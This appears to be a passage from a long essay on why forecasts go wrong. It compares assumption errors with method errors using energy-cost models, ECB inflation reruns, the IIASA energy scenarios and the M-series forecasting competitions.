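The first term comes from misjudging the rate and grows in proportion to the horizon. The rest is the sum of future shocks, which partly cancel. If the shocks are independent and normally distributed, the expected squared error, measured relative to the estimated variance of the yearly shocks, is

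(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

Here h represents the shocks and h²/m the misjudged rate. The table shows how much of the squared error comes from the rate.

| Horizon | Share from the rate, 5 years of past changes | Share from the rate, 20 years of past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50% | 20% |
| 10 years | 67% | 33% |
| 20 years | 80% | 50% |

When a forecast is based on five years of past changes, the typical error is about three times as large twenty years ahead as five years ahead. Most of the twenty-year error comes from the assumed growth rate, much as Ascher would expect. The forecaster has too little data to measure that rate well. None of this error is assumption drag, because the true rate in this model never changes.

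Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They forecast from every possible starting year using only the five latest yearly changes, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with horizon roughly as the formula predicts. Squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, a gap that closed when the model let part of one year's shock carry over into the next. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of that carry-over to match the errors, so the match in size does not independently confirm the model. Forecasts based on longer histories had smaller errors, as expected if rates of improvement are fairly stable.

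Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies favours that conclusion. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. They used the full record to decide which to drop, so a forecaster extrapolating early falls in a technology's cost could not have known that it belonged among the 13. However, they report that their basic results hold up when they vary which data they include. They acknowledge that some of the remaining series contain structural breaks, but find these too small and too rare to make forecasting useless.

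The model can be tested on solar panel prices recorded after it was developed. Panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and the model's downward drift of about 10% a year implies roughly 30 cents in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives the 2023 cost as 26 cents, or a little less in 2013 dollars. That is a good result for a ten-year forecast of a price that fell by more than two thirds.

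### Experts against models on energy costs

Hindcasting shows how a rule would have performed, but not whether experts would have done better. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares expert and model-based forecasts with actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies. The expert forecasts came from past elicitations, in which researchers question specialists individually and record a range of possible values as well as a best guess. The model-based forecasts used earlier data and four versions of Wright's and Moore's laws.

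The models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Wider ranges could explain that result, but CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by one of the institutes involved, reports that the models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies. This is better evidence than Mullins's audit because the experts and models forecast the same quantities. It is still a small sample of related technologies over at most ten years, and the researchers warn against concluding that models generally beat experts.

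For five of the six technologies, cost forecasts from both experts and models were too high. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, so that costs fell faster than before. If so, the better method reduced the error but did not correct the mistaken assumption that progress would continue at its old pace.

Experts may do better when researchers ask them about a technology's design, which they know, instead of how fast its cost will fall. The 2026 paper *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a procedure in which engineers rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation it needs. Researchers then use the records of similar technologies to convert the ratings into a rate of cost decline. When Sievert and colleagues checked the procedure on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated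 solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. Overlap is a lenient test, since a very wide range would pass it easily.

### Whether method and assumption can be separated

Ascher could reply that a trend forecast rests on the assumption that the past rate will continue. Suppose an expert in 1980 had believed that solar costs would fall by 10% a year, and an analyst had got the same 10% from a fitted line. Their forecasts would be identical, but Mullins would have classified one as expert opinion and the other as trend analysis. So when trend forecasts beat expert forecasts, we could credit either the method or the assumption that the past rate would continue. Forecaster B's elasticity raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because it was part estimate and part belief.

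Taken to its limit, the objection makes the dispute meaningless, because any two methods that turn the same data into different forecasts must differ in some assumption. Farmer and Lafond, for example, found their random walk more accurate on average than the usual practice of fitting a straight line to the logarithm of cost, especially at short horizons. This looks like purely an effect of method, since both methods assume a constant rate of decline, but someone determined to attribute it to an assumption could point to how each method treats a year of unusually high costs. The fitted line treats it as a temporary departure from the trend, while the random walk treats it as a new starting point.

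Recent work on hydrogen shows how much such a choice can matter. Electrolysers, which use electricity to split water, come in two main types, alkaline and PEM (proton exchange membrane). In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) assumed that the cost of the core unit falls by 20% with each doubling of installed capacity, but varied which capacity counts. PEM remains more expensive than Western alkaline units if capacity of either type lowers the cost of both, but eventually becomes cheaper if each type's cost falls only with its own capacity.

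The difference comes from the starting point. The world already has about 24 gigawatts of electrolysers, nearly all alkaline. At a 20% learning rate, growing from 24 to 100 gigawatts is about two doublings, which cuts costs by 37%. If PEM alone grows from 1 gigawatt to 50, that is more than five and a half doublings, and costs fall by 72%. A reader who saw only the learning rate would miss the assumption that matters most. A model's structure can change a forecast greatly, but there are no outcomes yet to show which structure is more accurate.

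Simulations can separate errors of method from errors of assumption more cleanly, because the assumption can be made true by construction. Forecasters often expect a new technology to follow an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off at a ceiling. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, simulated such growth and found that standard ways of fitting the curve put the ceiling too low, sometimes even after 30% of the growth had happened. The assumed shape was correct, so the error came from the statistical technique. A forecaster could therefore project that solar growth will level off too soon without having assumed it would.

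For real forecasts, an investigator could vary the growth rate and the formula separately, by putting the experts' rates through a simple trend formula and rates estimated from recent data through the large models. If the recent rates improve forecasts whatever the formula, the assumption was the main problem. If one formula does better with either set of rates, the method explains the improvement. Mullins's audit can't separate the two effects because it records each forecast's method but not its assumed growth rate.

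Such a test would also need a fixed rule for measuring the recent rate, because the rate depends on the period chosen. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of launch costs, projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. Its central case extends the growth in launched cargo since 2010, when a statistical test suggests that progress sped up. The study also tries periods of ten and thirty years. An analyst who chooses the period after seeing the results is relying on judgement again, and people who extrapolate the abilities of AI can do the same. Farmer and Lafond avoided this problem by using the same period length for every technology in their main test.

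A fixed rule for extrapolating trends also incorporates a new trend automatically, as the simple population extrapolations did, though it adjusts slowly if it uses a long window of past data. If trend extrapolations beat experts mainly because they use more current rates, the result supports Ascher's explanation as much as it contradicts his view that method matters less than core assumptions.

Baumgärtner and Farmer come closest to the test described above. They compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models, which are large simulations of the economy, energy and climate used in UN climate reports. For solar power, 85% of the scenarios had higher investment costs in 2040 than their middle forecast. Many also started from a current cost that was too high. Once they corrected the starting costs, their middle forecast agreed well with most of the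 scenarios. They conclude that the gap probably came from outdated input data rather than from how the models work.

This supports Ascher, because a large simulation and a simple trend gave similar answers once they started from the same costs. But both are forecasts, and nobody will know until 2040 which was more accurate. The old starting costs count as assumption drag only if newer figures were available when the modellers set them. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues (2025), in *Are we too pessimistic?*, suggest that the problem is widespread. According to pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025), they reviewed 40 studies and 150 long-term scenarios and found that most studies overestimate the cost of renewable energy. They blame inaccurate learning curves and other modelling choices, so better starting data may not be enough everywhere.

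In the same paper, Baumgärtner and Farmer give a reason to care about method. They split the cost of wind power into the turbine and everything else, such as foundations, installation and permits. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs have not fallen in almost three decades. A single trend fitted to the total would keep falling indefinitely. Forecasting the parts separately gives a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, because the other costs remain even if turbines become very cheap. As with the Californian count of air conditioners, breaking the total into parts led the forecasters to consider an assumption they might otherwise have missed.

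## Running models again with the inputs that came true

Once a forecast's target date has passed, an investigator can rerun the original model with the actual input values, as in the example of Forecaster B. This is the most direct test of Ascher's claim that assumptions cause most of the error, because it changes the assumptions and keeps the method the same.

### Input error and model error

Let y be the outcome, f the model, a the inputs the forecaster assumed and x the inputs that came true. The forecast was f(a), and its error splits into two parts:

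y − f(a) = [f(x) − f(a)] + [y − f(x)]

The first bracket is the input error, which disappears when the investigator enters the true inputs. The second is the model error, which remains. A positive error here means the forecast was too low.

Suppose a central bank forecasts inflation of 2% and the outcome is 10%. Its economists run the model again with the actual energy prices and get 7.6%. The input error is therefore 5.6 of the 8 points, or 70%, and the model error is the other 2.4.

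That percentage is easy to overinterpret. Suppose the bank's model adds 0.14 points of inflation for each 1% rise in energy prices, when the true figure is 0.20. The bank assumed energy prices would not rise, but they rose by 40%.

| Energy price rise entered | Model as built (0.14) | Correct model (0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (assumed) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 40% (actual) | 7.6% | 10.0% |

Correcting the model alone would have removed none of the error, because a weak response to energy prices doesn't affect the forecast when the forecaster assumes prices won't change. Correcting the input alone removes 70% of the error, and removing the other 30% requires correcting both. The formula attributes that 30% to the model only because the rerun uses the model as built. If the same calculation started from the correct model, it would attribute the whole error to the inputs.

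Percentages are meaningless when the two parts of the error have opposite signs. If the forecast was 9%, the outcome 10% and the rerun 14%, the input error is +5 points and the model error is −4, so the input error is 500% of the one-point miss. The forecast was nearly right because two large errors cancelled, and true inputs would have made it worse. Large errors also cancelled in EIA's exact forecast of American oil use in 1990. Reporting both parts in percentage points avoids this problem.

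Forecasters also adjust their models' results by hand. Say the bank's staff distrusted the model's 2% and published 3%, making the published error 7 points. If the investigator compares the published figure with the rerun's 7.6%, the inputs explain 4.6 of the 7 points, or 66%. If the investigator also adds the staff's extra point to the rerun, the inputs explain 5.6 points, or 80%. The right choice depends on why the staff made the adjustment. If they suspected that energy prices would rise, they would have dropped it on learning the actual prices. If they thought the model responded too weakly, they would have kept it and perhaps made it larger. The investigator has to guess which applies unless the staff recorded their reasons.

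### Oil prices after 1980

A writer for the International Association for Energy Economics recalls that the vast majority of experts in 1980 thought oil prices would never decline. By the first half of 1986, crude oil had fallen to about $12 a barrel. Gately (1986) writes in *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* that this was the same as the 1974 price and, adjusted for inflation, close to the price just before the first big increase in 1973.

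*Oil Price Forecasting in the 1980s* (Huntington, 1994) examines why forecasts made in 1980 were wrong. Up to 1986, most of the gap between forecast and actual prices came from assumptions about how fast national income would grow and how much oil producers outside the OPEC cartel could supply. After 1986, the way the models represented demand became particularly troublesome because it misrepresented how users adjust to a change in price.

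It makes sense that this fault appeared late, because people respond to expensive oil largely by replacing cars, boilers and machinery, which takes years. Suppose the price doubles, and users complete a tenth of their remaining adjustment each year. If demand eventually falls by 0.6% for each 1% rise in price, but the model uses 0.3%, the model will overstate demand by only 4% after two years, too little for a short test to catch. After ten years, the error will be 14.5%.

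Huntington's result for the years to 1986 supports Ascher, but this depends partly on what counts as an input. High prices encourage drilling outside OPEC, and misjudging the supply from there is an input error if the model takes that supply as given, but a model error if it calculates supply from the price. The result also doesn't show whether the assumptions of 1980 were outdated. Anyone who still expected postwar growth rates was ignoring seven years of slower growth, but the deep recession of the early 1980s had not happened yet.

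### Euro-area inflation in 2021 and 2022

The numbers in the central bank example are close to real ones. In December 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine, staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) and the euro area's national central banks published a forecast for inflation at the end of 2022 that was almost 8 percentage points too low. In *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model*, Angelini, Darracq Pariès and Zimic (2025) reran a model that the ECB regularly uses to check its forecasts, using the actual energy and food prices, fiscal policy, interest rates, exchange rates and foreign demand. Energy and food prices accounted for about 70% of the error in the last quarter of 2022.

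An earlier study found much the same for the start of the surge. In *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections*, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022) estimated that wrong assumptions, especially about energy prices, explained about three-quarters of the errors in 2021 and early 2022. They multiplied each assumption's error by the response the bank's models give to it, rather than rerunning the whole model. The forecast for the first quarter of 2022, made only one quarter earlier, was 2.0 points too low, the largest miss at that horizon since the staff began forecasting in 1998. Wrong assumptions and related errors in energy inflation contributed 1.6 of those points.

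Both estimates probably make the models look better than they were. Consumer prices of energy and food are part of the inflation index the bank is trying to forecast. If energy makes up a tenth of household spending and its price rises by 40%, it adds 4 percentage points to inflation, so an economist who enters that figure has supplied part of the answer. Chahad and colleagues also favoured the models by counting as assumption error any part of the miss in energy inflation that oil prices and exchange rates could not explain. Some of that part may have come from suppliers passing on wholesale prices faster than expected. In some countries households paid the higher electricity prices almost at once, whereas suppliers had historically taken three to twelve months to pass them on. A model ought to describe how quickly that happens, so this part looks more like model error.

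The 70% also describes the model's forecast, which may not exactly match the published one because Angelini and colleagues left out any adjustments the staff had made. Not all the inputs pushed inflation in the same direction. Governments unexpectedly held down households' costs, which made inflation in 2023 lower than it would otherwise have been, and the effect reversed in early 2024 as they withdrew some of the support.

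The estimated effect of interest rates depends on what the analyst holds fixed. Entering the actual rates, which were far higher than the bank had assumed, barely changed the inflation error. But the exchange rate was a separate input there, so higher interest rates could not affect inflation through it. When Angelini and colleagues let the model respond fully, they estimated that inflation at the end of 2024 would have been 0.7 percentage points higher if rates had stayed on the path assumed in 2021, and 2 points higher if people had also begun to base their long-term expectations on past inflation instead of the bank's target.

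The error that remained after the rerun came mostly from core inflation, which excludes energy and food. The model's link between energy costs and other prices was too weak, and strengthening it cut the average error in core inflation by about 60%. The model had also forecast that wages and employment would fall in the downturn, but both rose fairly strongly. The economists therefore raised the response of wages to past inflation by a quarter and weakened the usual link between output and jobs, which improved the fit further.

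They made these repairs knowing the outcome, so the better fit helps locate the fault but doesn't prove that the repaired model would forecast better next time. The old link may have been about right for ordinary changes in energy prices. Angelini and colleagues suggest that firms may have passed on more of their costs because the shock was so large. In that case the model error, like the last 30% in the table, would not have shown up without the input error.

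### When model error dominated

*An updated assessment of short-term inflation projections by Eurosystem and ECB staff* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts made one quarter ahead. The share of the error that assumptions could not explain grew during 2022, to 50% in the third quarter and almost 100% in the fourth.

The 2025 study attributes 70% of the error for that same quarter to energy and food prices. The two results are compatible because they concern forecasts made nine months apart. In December 2021 the staff did not know that an invasion would raise energy prices. By September 2022 they did, but they misjudged how far and how fast higher costs would spread to other prices. Wholesale gas and electricity prices in the last quarter were well below what they had assumed, so using the actual prices would probably have lowered a forecast that was already too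 low.

The September forecast was also far more accurate. Its error was back within the usual pre-pandemic range, whereas the December 2021 forecast had an error of almost 8 points. When the model accounts for a large share of the error, it can mean only that the assumed inputs were close to what happened. Inputs soon became a larger source of error again. ECB (2024) reports that energy prices caused significant errors in 2023, this time by falling faster than expected.

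In Huntington's oil forecasts, too, wrong inputs caused most of the error at first, and how the models represented people's responses mattered more later. In a starker case from the audits of American energy demand, models could match actual consumption only if analysts entered prices several times higher than the real ones. The share of error due to assumptions therefore varies with the forecast horizon, how much the inputs moved and how long people have had to react.

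### Wrong but not outdated

The ECB's staff take their energy prices from futures markets, where traders agree now on a price for later delivery. They update these prices for every forecast, without adjusting them to fit their own views. The assumptions of December 2021 were therefore about as up to date as possible, but they were still badly wrong because traders had not foreseen the rise in energy prices either. In the last quarter of 2021, wholesale gas prices were 540% higher than a year earlier and electricity prices 390% higher. Those increases were around four times the previous records since 2005.

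No other common assumption would have done much better. Some institutions assume the oil price will stay where it is, and Chahad and colleagues found that this assumption would have reduced the errors only slightly. All the public and private forecasters they compared underestimated euro-area inflation in 2021 and early 2022, and the American and British central banks made similar errors for their own economies.

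There is one small, possible case of assumption drag. The staff had long used the oil price as a guide to energy prices, which worked until gas prices stopped moving with oil prices in 2021. By the spring of 2022 the staff had added separate assumptions for gas and electricity, which was quick by the standards of this field. The new assumptions had much larger errors than the oil assumption because gas and electricity prices were so erratic.

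The ECB studies are therefore good evidence for Ascher's first claim, that assumptions cause most of the error, at least for forecasts made a year ahead during a large shock. They give little support to his second claim, that the assumptions were outdated, because an office that updated its inputs daily would have made nearly the same error in December 2021. The period studied also favours the first claim, since input errors look largest when inputs move sharply. Before the pandemic, the same assumptions typically contributed about 0.2 points to the error one quarter ahead.

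### When outsiders cannot rerun the model

Most forecasting institutions do not share their models, and few document their assumptions consistently, but outsiders can still check whether forecasts with worse assumptions were less accurate. Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult (2025), in *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy*, tested this on 1,460 forecasts of German economic growth that 12 institutions made for 1992 to 2019. They compared the squared error of each forecast with the squared errors of its assumptions about the oil price, the dollar exchange rate and world trade. Fewer than 700 of the forecasts included all three assumptions.

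Ordinary regression, which fits a line through the data, gives a fair estimate of the assumptions' effect only if errors in the assumptions arise independently and then cause errors in the growth forecast. But a surprise in German growth can affect world trade, and other events can move both. The records are also inconsistent, because some institutions report an annual average for an assumption and others an end-of-year value. Random noise in the recorded assumptions makes their effect look weaker than it is.

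As a remedy, Heinisch and colleagues used only the part of an institution's assumption error that they could predict from the other institutions' average error for the same year and horizon. The institution's own slips or odd definitions cannot have caused that average. The team combined this with machine-learning methods, which allow for many differences between institutions and years without assuming straight-line relationships.

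The correction raised the estimated effect of world trade errors. In the regressions used to check the approach, a squared error of 1 in the trade assumption added about 0.08 to the squared error in growth without the correction and about 0.11 with it. For a trade assumption that is 5 points off, the added squared error rises from 2.0 to about 2.7. Some of the same researchers had earlier used ordinary regressions to estimate that perfect assumptions would cut the typical German forecast error by about a quarter. That estimate may therefore be too low.

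The correction could itself attribute forecast errors to the trade assumption that had other causes. In a worldwide slump, every institution overestimates trade at once, and German output also falls for reasons unrelated to exports, such as trouble at domestic banks. The other institutions' average error reflects the whole slump, not only the fall in trade. The estimates stayed large when the team controlled for the year, which makes this problem less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

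Heinisch and colleagues describe a positive effect for oil when discussing their estimates, but conclude that it is ambiguous because, in several versions, larger errors in the oil price went with smaller errors in growth. Errors that cancel each other out could produce this pattern.

### The IIASA energy study

A rerun is least informative when a model does little more than return its inputs. The best-documented example is the world energy study that Keepin reproduced with a hand calculator. More than 140 scientists worked on the study, which the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) published in 1981. It used three linked computer models to produce a high and a low scenario for each of seven world regions up to 2030.

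In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, Keepin (1983) sketched oil supply for the region containing Western Europe and Japan using the scenario's inputs. These divided the oil in the ground into three grades, costing about $12, $20 and $26 a barrel, and set a ceiling on how much oil the region could extract and import in each five-year period. Keepin assumed that the region would extract the cheapest grade at the maximum rate until none was left, then move to the next, and import as much as the ceiling allowed. The published figures fell almost exactly on the lines he had sketched. Coal and natural gas were even easier to reproduce, because the published figures followed the ceilings.

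Keepin and Brian Wynne made the criticism more widely known in 1984. It covered only energy supply, because Keepin took the study's projected demand for electricity and liquid fuels as given. For supply, splitting the study's error into input error and model error would tell us very little. If a model's output f(x) is practically the same as its input x, running it with the true inputs leaves almost no model error, however good or bad the model is. Forecaster A's extended trend had the same property and cost much less to produce.

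Keepin's second finding shows another way the formula can mislead. The scenarios gave a large role to fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use. He traced this to a 2% cost advantage that the inputs introduced 25 years ahead. The supply model minimized cost, so a tiny difference could determine which technology dominated. If the true costs had differed by 3% the other way, a rerun might have given a very different energy system, and under the formula the error would have counted as an input error. But nobody can know costs that precisely 25 years in advance, so the fault lies at least as much in a method whose results depend so heavily on a 2% difference.

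Wolf Häfele, who led the study, and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner replied in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984). They argued that Keepin had mistaken the purpose of the models, which was to keep many assumptions consistent across regions, not to forecast. In their view, the answers looked trivial only after somebody had found them, and the real work had been setting the ceilings. For coal, that meant consulting experts on what Western Europe could mine, judging how much other regions would be willing to export, and allowing for the capacity of harbours and transport. They acknowledged that some judgements had been made outside the formal models and considered this "a virtue, not a vice".

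Häfele and Rogner also found a serious problem in one of Keepin's tests. He had written that raising the cost of nuclear power by 16% and the limit on coal by 7% would eliminate nuclear electricity from North America's low scenario by 2030. But his 7% referred to total coal over the whole period, and his limit for 2030 was nearly 40% higher. When they reran the model with a true 7% increase, the scenario still included nuclear power in 2030.

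Their rerun still supports Keepin's case more than their own. Average nuclear output in 2030 fell by two-thirds, from 491 gigawatts to 160, and output from coal rose more than sevenfold. A 16% error in forecasting the cost of nuclear power fifty years ahead would be unremarkable. Despite the tone of the exchange, both sides traced the results to the inputs. They disagreed about whether those inputs were research findings or opinions.

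In *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1993), Leo Schrattenholzer, a member of the original team, compared the scenarios with what happened. He recalled that the designers had wanted an even chance that world energy use would fall between the high and low scenarios, which weakens the defence that they were not forecasting. Up to 1990, actual use stayed closest to the low scenario, so the informal judgements about total demand had worked fairly well.

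For later years he could only compare the scenarios with projections that other analysts had submitted to an international poll. The low scenario fell within the poll's range for most energy sources, but its nuclear figure for 2020 was at least three times the poll's middle projection. The team had settled most of its inputs between 1976 and 1979, and those inputs did not account for the Three Mile Island accident. The nuclear assumption was therefore already becoming outdated when the study came out in 1981, though much of what later held nuclear power back, including the Chernobyl disaster, had not yet happened.

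The institute also had a much simpler model, which extrapolated the market shares of energy sources. Its results suggested that nuclear power had been growing faster than earlier experience with energy sources would support. The team could have used these results to make a better assumption about nuclear power, but Schrattenholzer thinks it failed to heed them.

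## Competitions between methods on the same data

A forecasting competition reverses the rerun test by varying the method and holding the data fixed. The organisers collect many series, hold back the latest values of each and give every entrant the rest. Entrants forecast the withheld values, and the organisers score all the forecasts against the same outcomes. This prevents a method from looking accurate just because its users worked in a calm decade or forecast only a few years ahead, which could happen in Ascher's comparison and most later audits.

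### The dispute of the late 1970s

Most of the econometricians who answered Armstrong's survey in the 1970s trusted econometric methods for short-term forecasting, and complex ones in particular. Armstrong checked both beliefs against published studies. He found 16 short-range comparisons in which forecasters had used only the information available at the time. Econometric methods did better than extrapolation or judgement in six, worse in seven and about the same in three. None of the six wins was statistically significant.

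Eight other studies compared extrapolation with econometric models that used the actual values of their inputs. Extrapolation was still more accurate in six. This counts against Ascher's view that assumptions cause most of the error, at least over short horizons, because actual inputs should have given the models a large advantage. The differences were small enough that none of the eight studies reported statistical significance.

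Armstrong's evidence on complexity was more limited. Simpler methods won seven comparisons and more complex ones won four, but eight of the eleven only tested whether an analyst should weight several predictors equally or estimate the weights by regression. The typical task was predicting students' grades or choosing staff. Only one of the eleven concerned the economy.

Makridakis and Hibon (1979), in *Accuracy of Forecasting*, tested many methods on 111 series. At the time, statisticians favoured the Box-Jenkins method, in which an analyst chooses an equation linking each value of a series to earlier values and earlier errors. It was less accurate than two much simpler rules. Naive 2 repeats the latest value after adjusting for the season, and simple exponential smoothing averages past values, giving recent ones more weight. The gaps were small, at 1.4% and 2.6% according to Makridakis and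 Petropoulos (2020) in *The M4 competition*.

Statisticians criticized the result when the pair presented it to the Royal Statistical Society. Hyndman quotes the discussion in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*. Maurice Priestley argued that a method's performance depended on the model the series followed and on the analyst's ability to identify that model. Chris Chatfield suspected that the two researchers were more comfortable with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins. Chatfield's objection was fair, since one person had run every method in the study, and it led to a better test.

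### Simple methods and combinations

For the first M competition, now called M1, Makridakis recruited experts to run the methods they knew best. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports results for 24 methods and 1,001 series from companies, industries, national accounts and demography. Box-Jenkins took more than an hour per series, so the expert running it forecast only a sample of 111.

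Across all the series, none of the leading methods ranked significantly better than simple exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data. But Holt's method, which extends a trend, ranked significantly better on yearly data and significantly worse on monthly data. The organisers suggested that sophisticated methods have no advantage when a series is mostly noise, as monthly figures for a single company often are. Differences between series were also statistically much stronger than differences between methods, so accuracy depended more on the series than on the method.

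They had expected forecasts made before 1974 to be more accurate than later ones, but found no significant difference. This is surprising given how badly the break of 1973 damaged long-range energy forecasts. Short horizons are a likely reason, since a wrong growth rate compounds little in 18 months.

In M1, averaging the forecasts of several methods also gave better results, on average, than the individual methods did. Suppose the outcome is 100 and two methods forecast 110 and 94. Their errors are 10 and 6, but their average, 102, is only 2 too high. If they forecast 110 and 106 instead, the average is 8 too high, the same as their average error. Averaging therefore helps only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. Different methods applied to a noisy series often err in different directions, but energy forecasters who all assumed 7% growth erred in the same direction.

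Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, report that combining forecasts from different well-tested methods reduced error by an average of 18% across 16 comparisons. They also calculate that an average of three kinds of exponential smoothing had a 27% smaller error than Box-Jenkins in the M2 competition, but only a 4% smaller error in M3. The M3 result is the better guide because it covers 3,003 series, compared with 29 in M2.

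M3's organisers concluded in 2000 that it confirmed their earlier findings. Hyndman disagrees, because the two best methods did not look simple. One was ForecastPro, a commercial program that chooses between families of models for each series. The other, Theta, was described in a complicated way, but Hyndman and a colleague later showed that it amounts to averaging a straight-line trend and a form of exponential smoothing. The claim that simple methods win is hard to assess when a method's simplicity can go unrecognised.

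The strongest statement of that claim came in 2015, when Kesten Green and Armstrong reviewed 97 comparisons from 32 papers. They found no paper in which the balance of evidence favoured complexity. In the 25 papers that gave figures, errors from complex methods were 27% larger on average. Green and Armstrong called a method simple if the people using the forecast could easily understand it, and by that standard Theta might have counted as complex in 2000 and simple in 2003. The average also covers such different tasks that it is a poor guide to any one of them.

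The choice of studies is also a concern. In their 2014 paper with Graefe, the same researchers reported that all 150 comparisons they had found supported their guidelines for conservative forecasting. Even a better method should sometimes lose by chance, especially in small studies, so a perfect record suggests that the search or the classification favoured the guidelines.

### Hybrid and machine-learning methods

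The M4 competition, held in 2018, used 100,000 time series. Slawek Smyl, a forecaster at Uber, won with a method that combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. Makridakis and Petropoulos report that his error was 9.4% lower than that of the main benchmark, an average of three simple methods. Error was measured as the gap between forecast and outcome, as a percentage of the average of the two. Sixteen entries beat the benchmark.

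Makridakis, who had reported for forty years that complexity did not improve accuracy, now wrote with Petropoulos that M4 had proved complex methods well ahead. They contrast an improvement of 19.3% over Naive 2 with the figures from 1979 and M3, where the gain was 2.46%, and describe a long winter followed by spring. But the figures are on different scales. The 2.46 appears to be a gap in percentage points, while the 19.3% is the gap divided by Smyl's error. Naive 2's average error was about 15.5% in M3, and in M4 it was 13.6%, compared with Smyl's 11.4%. Dividing each gap by Naive 2's error gives an improvement of about 16% in both competitions. This comparison therefore shows no gain from M3 to M4, though they used different series. The 9.4% lead over the benchmark is better evidence for complex methods.

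In the M4 forecasting competition, all six entries that relied entirely on machine learning were less accurate than the benchmark, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020). Most of the top entries combined methods. The runner-up used machine learning only to decide how much weight to give each of several standard methods for each series. *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (Ankile and Krange, 2022) reports that the runner-up's error was 14% smaller than that of a plain average of the same methods. But a plain average that includes weak methods is easy to beat. The benchmark averaged three good methods, and even the winner beat it by less than 14%.

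Both leading entries learned from all the series together instead of fitting each one separately. A single series of 40 yearly values gives a neural network little data, but it can learn from thousands of such series what a forecaster would otherwise have to assume, such as how trends usually fade or how much weight to put on the latest figure.

The M5 data suited this approach even better. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes 42,840 related series of Walmart's daily sales, from single products in single shops up to totals. Entrants also received prices, promotions and special events, and they forecast 28 days ahead. The winning machine-learning entry's error was about 22% lower than the best benchmark's. That benchmark automatically picked an exponential smoothing model for each product in each shop and added up the forecasts.

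Yet only 7.5% of the teams beat that benchmark, and even the winner was more accurate on just 58.5% of the series. A company deciding whether to use the benchmark would need to know whether its own team is more like the 7.5% that beat it or the 92.5% that didn't. In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions’ winners*, Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues accept that M5 is strong evidence for machine learning but note that it was the first such result and might not recur.

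Since 2024, companies have released large forecasting models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, that are pretrained on huge collections of time series. A user supplies the history of a new series and gets a forecast without fitting anything. In 2025, pretrained models led GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark from Salesforce researchers, ahead of statistical methods fitted to each series. If that advantage lasts, it will strengthen the case that method matters for short-range forecasts.

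It may not hold up in full, because test data can leak into training. M4's organisers published all their series, including the outcomes, so anyone can add them to a training set. GIFT-Eval's leaderboard marks models whose training data overlap with its tests, but leaks can also be indirect. For example, a model trained on one airline's passenger numbers up to 2022 might "forecast" the 2020 collapse in air travel for another airline in a test that starts from 2019. Such leaks would inflate a model's measured accuracy most at structural breaks, where real forecasters do worst.

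The surest protection is to ask for forecasts of things that have not happened yet. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, did so in twelve rounds over almost a year. For each of 100 shares and funds, teams gave the probability that its return over the next four weeks would rank in each fifth of the group. Only 23% of teams beat the forecasting benchmark. Share prices are an extreme case, because traders quickly remove any pattern that a method could exploit.

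### Why simple rules recover after a break

The econometricians David Hendry and Michael Clements offer the best explanation of why crude rules did so well against carefully built models. In *Economic Forecasting* (2001), they assume that every model is wrong in many ways and that economies sometimes shift suddenly. They chose these assumptions because competitions had contradicted the older theory, which assumed that the model describes the economy well and that the economy's structure stays much the same. Under the older assumptions, the best model of the past gives the best forecasts, and averaging it with worse models can only do harm.

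They list nine sources of forecast error and argue that a shift in the average level or trend of a series causes most of the error. The table shows a series that averaged 100 over its first ten years and then moved to around 120, along with each one-year-ahead forecast and its error in brackets. A negative error means the forecast was too low.

| Year | Outcome | Old average | Average of all data so far | Latest value |
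|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 119 | 100 (−19) | 100.0 (−19.0) | 101 (−18) |
| 12 | 121 | 100 (−21) | 101.7 (−19.3) | 119 (−2) |
| 13 | 120 | 100 (−20) | 103.3 (−16.7) | 121 (+1) |
| 14 | 122 | 100 (−22) | 104.6 (−17.4) | 120 (−2) |
| 15 | 118 | 100 (−18) | 105.9 (−12.1) | 122 (+4) |

All three rules fail to predict the shift. The latest-value rule is accurate again within a year, while the old average stays too low. Updating the average with new data corrects it only slowly, because ten old values still outweigh a few new ones. An analyst can therefore re-estimate a model every year, as good practice requires, and still make errors that look exactly like assumption drag.

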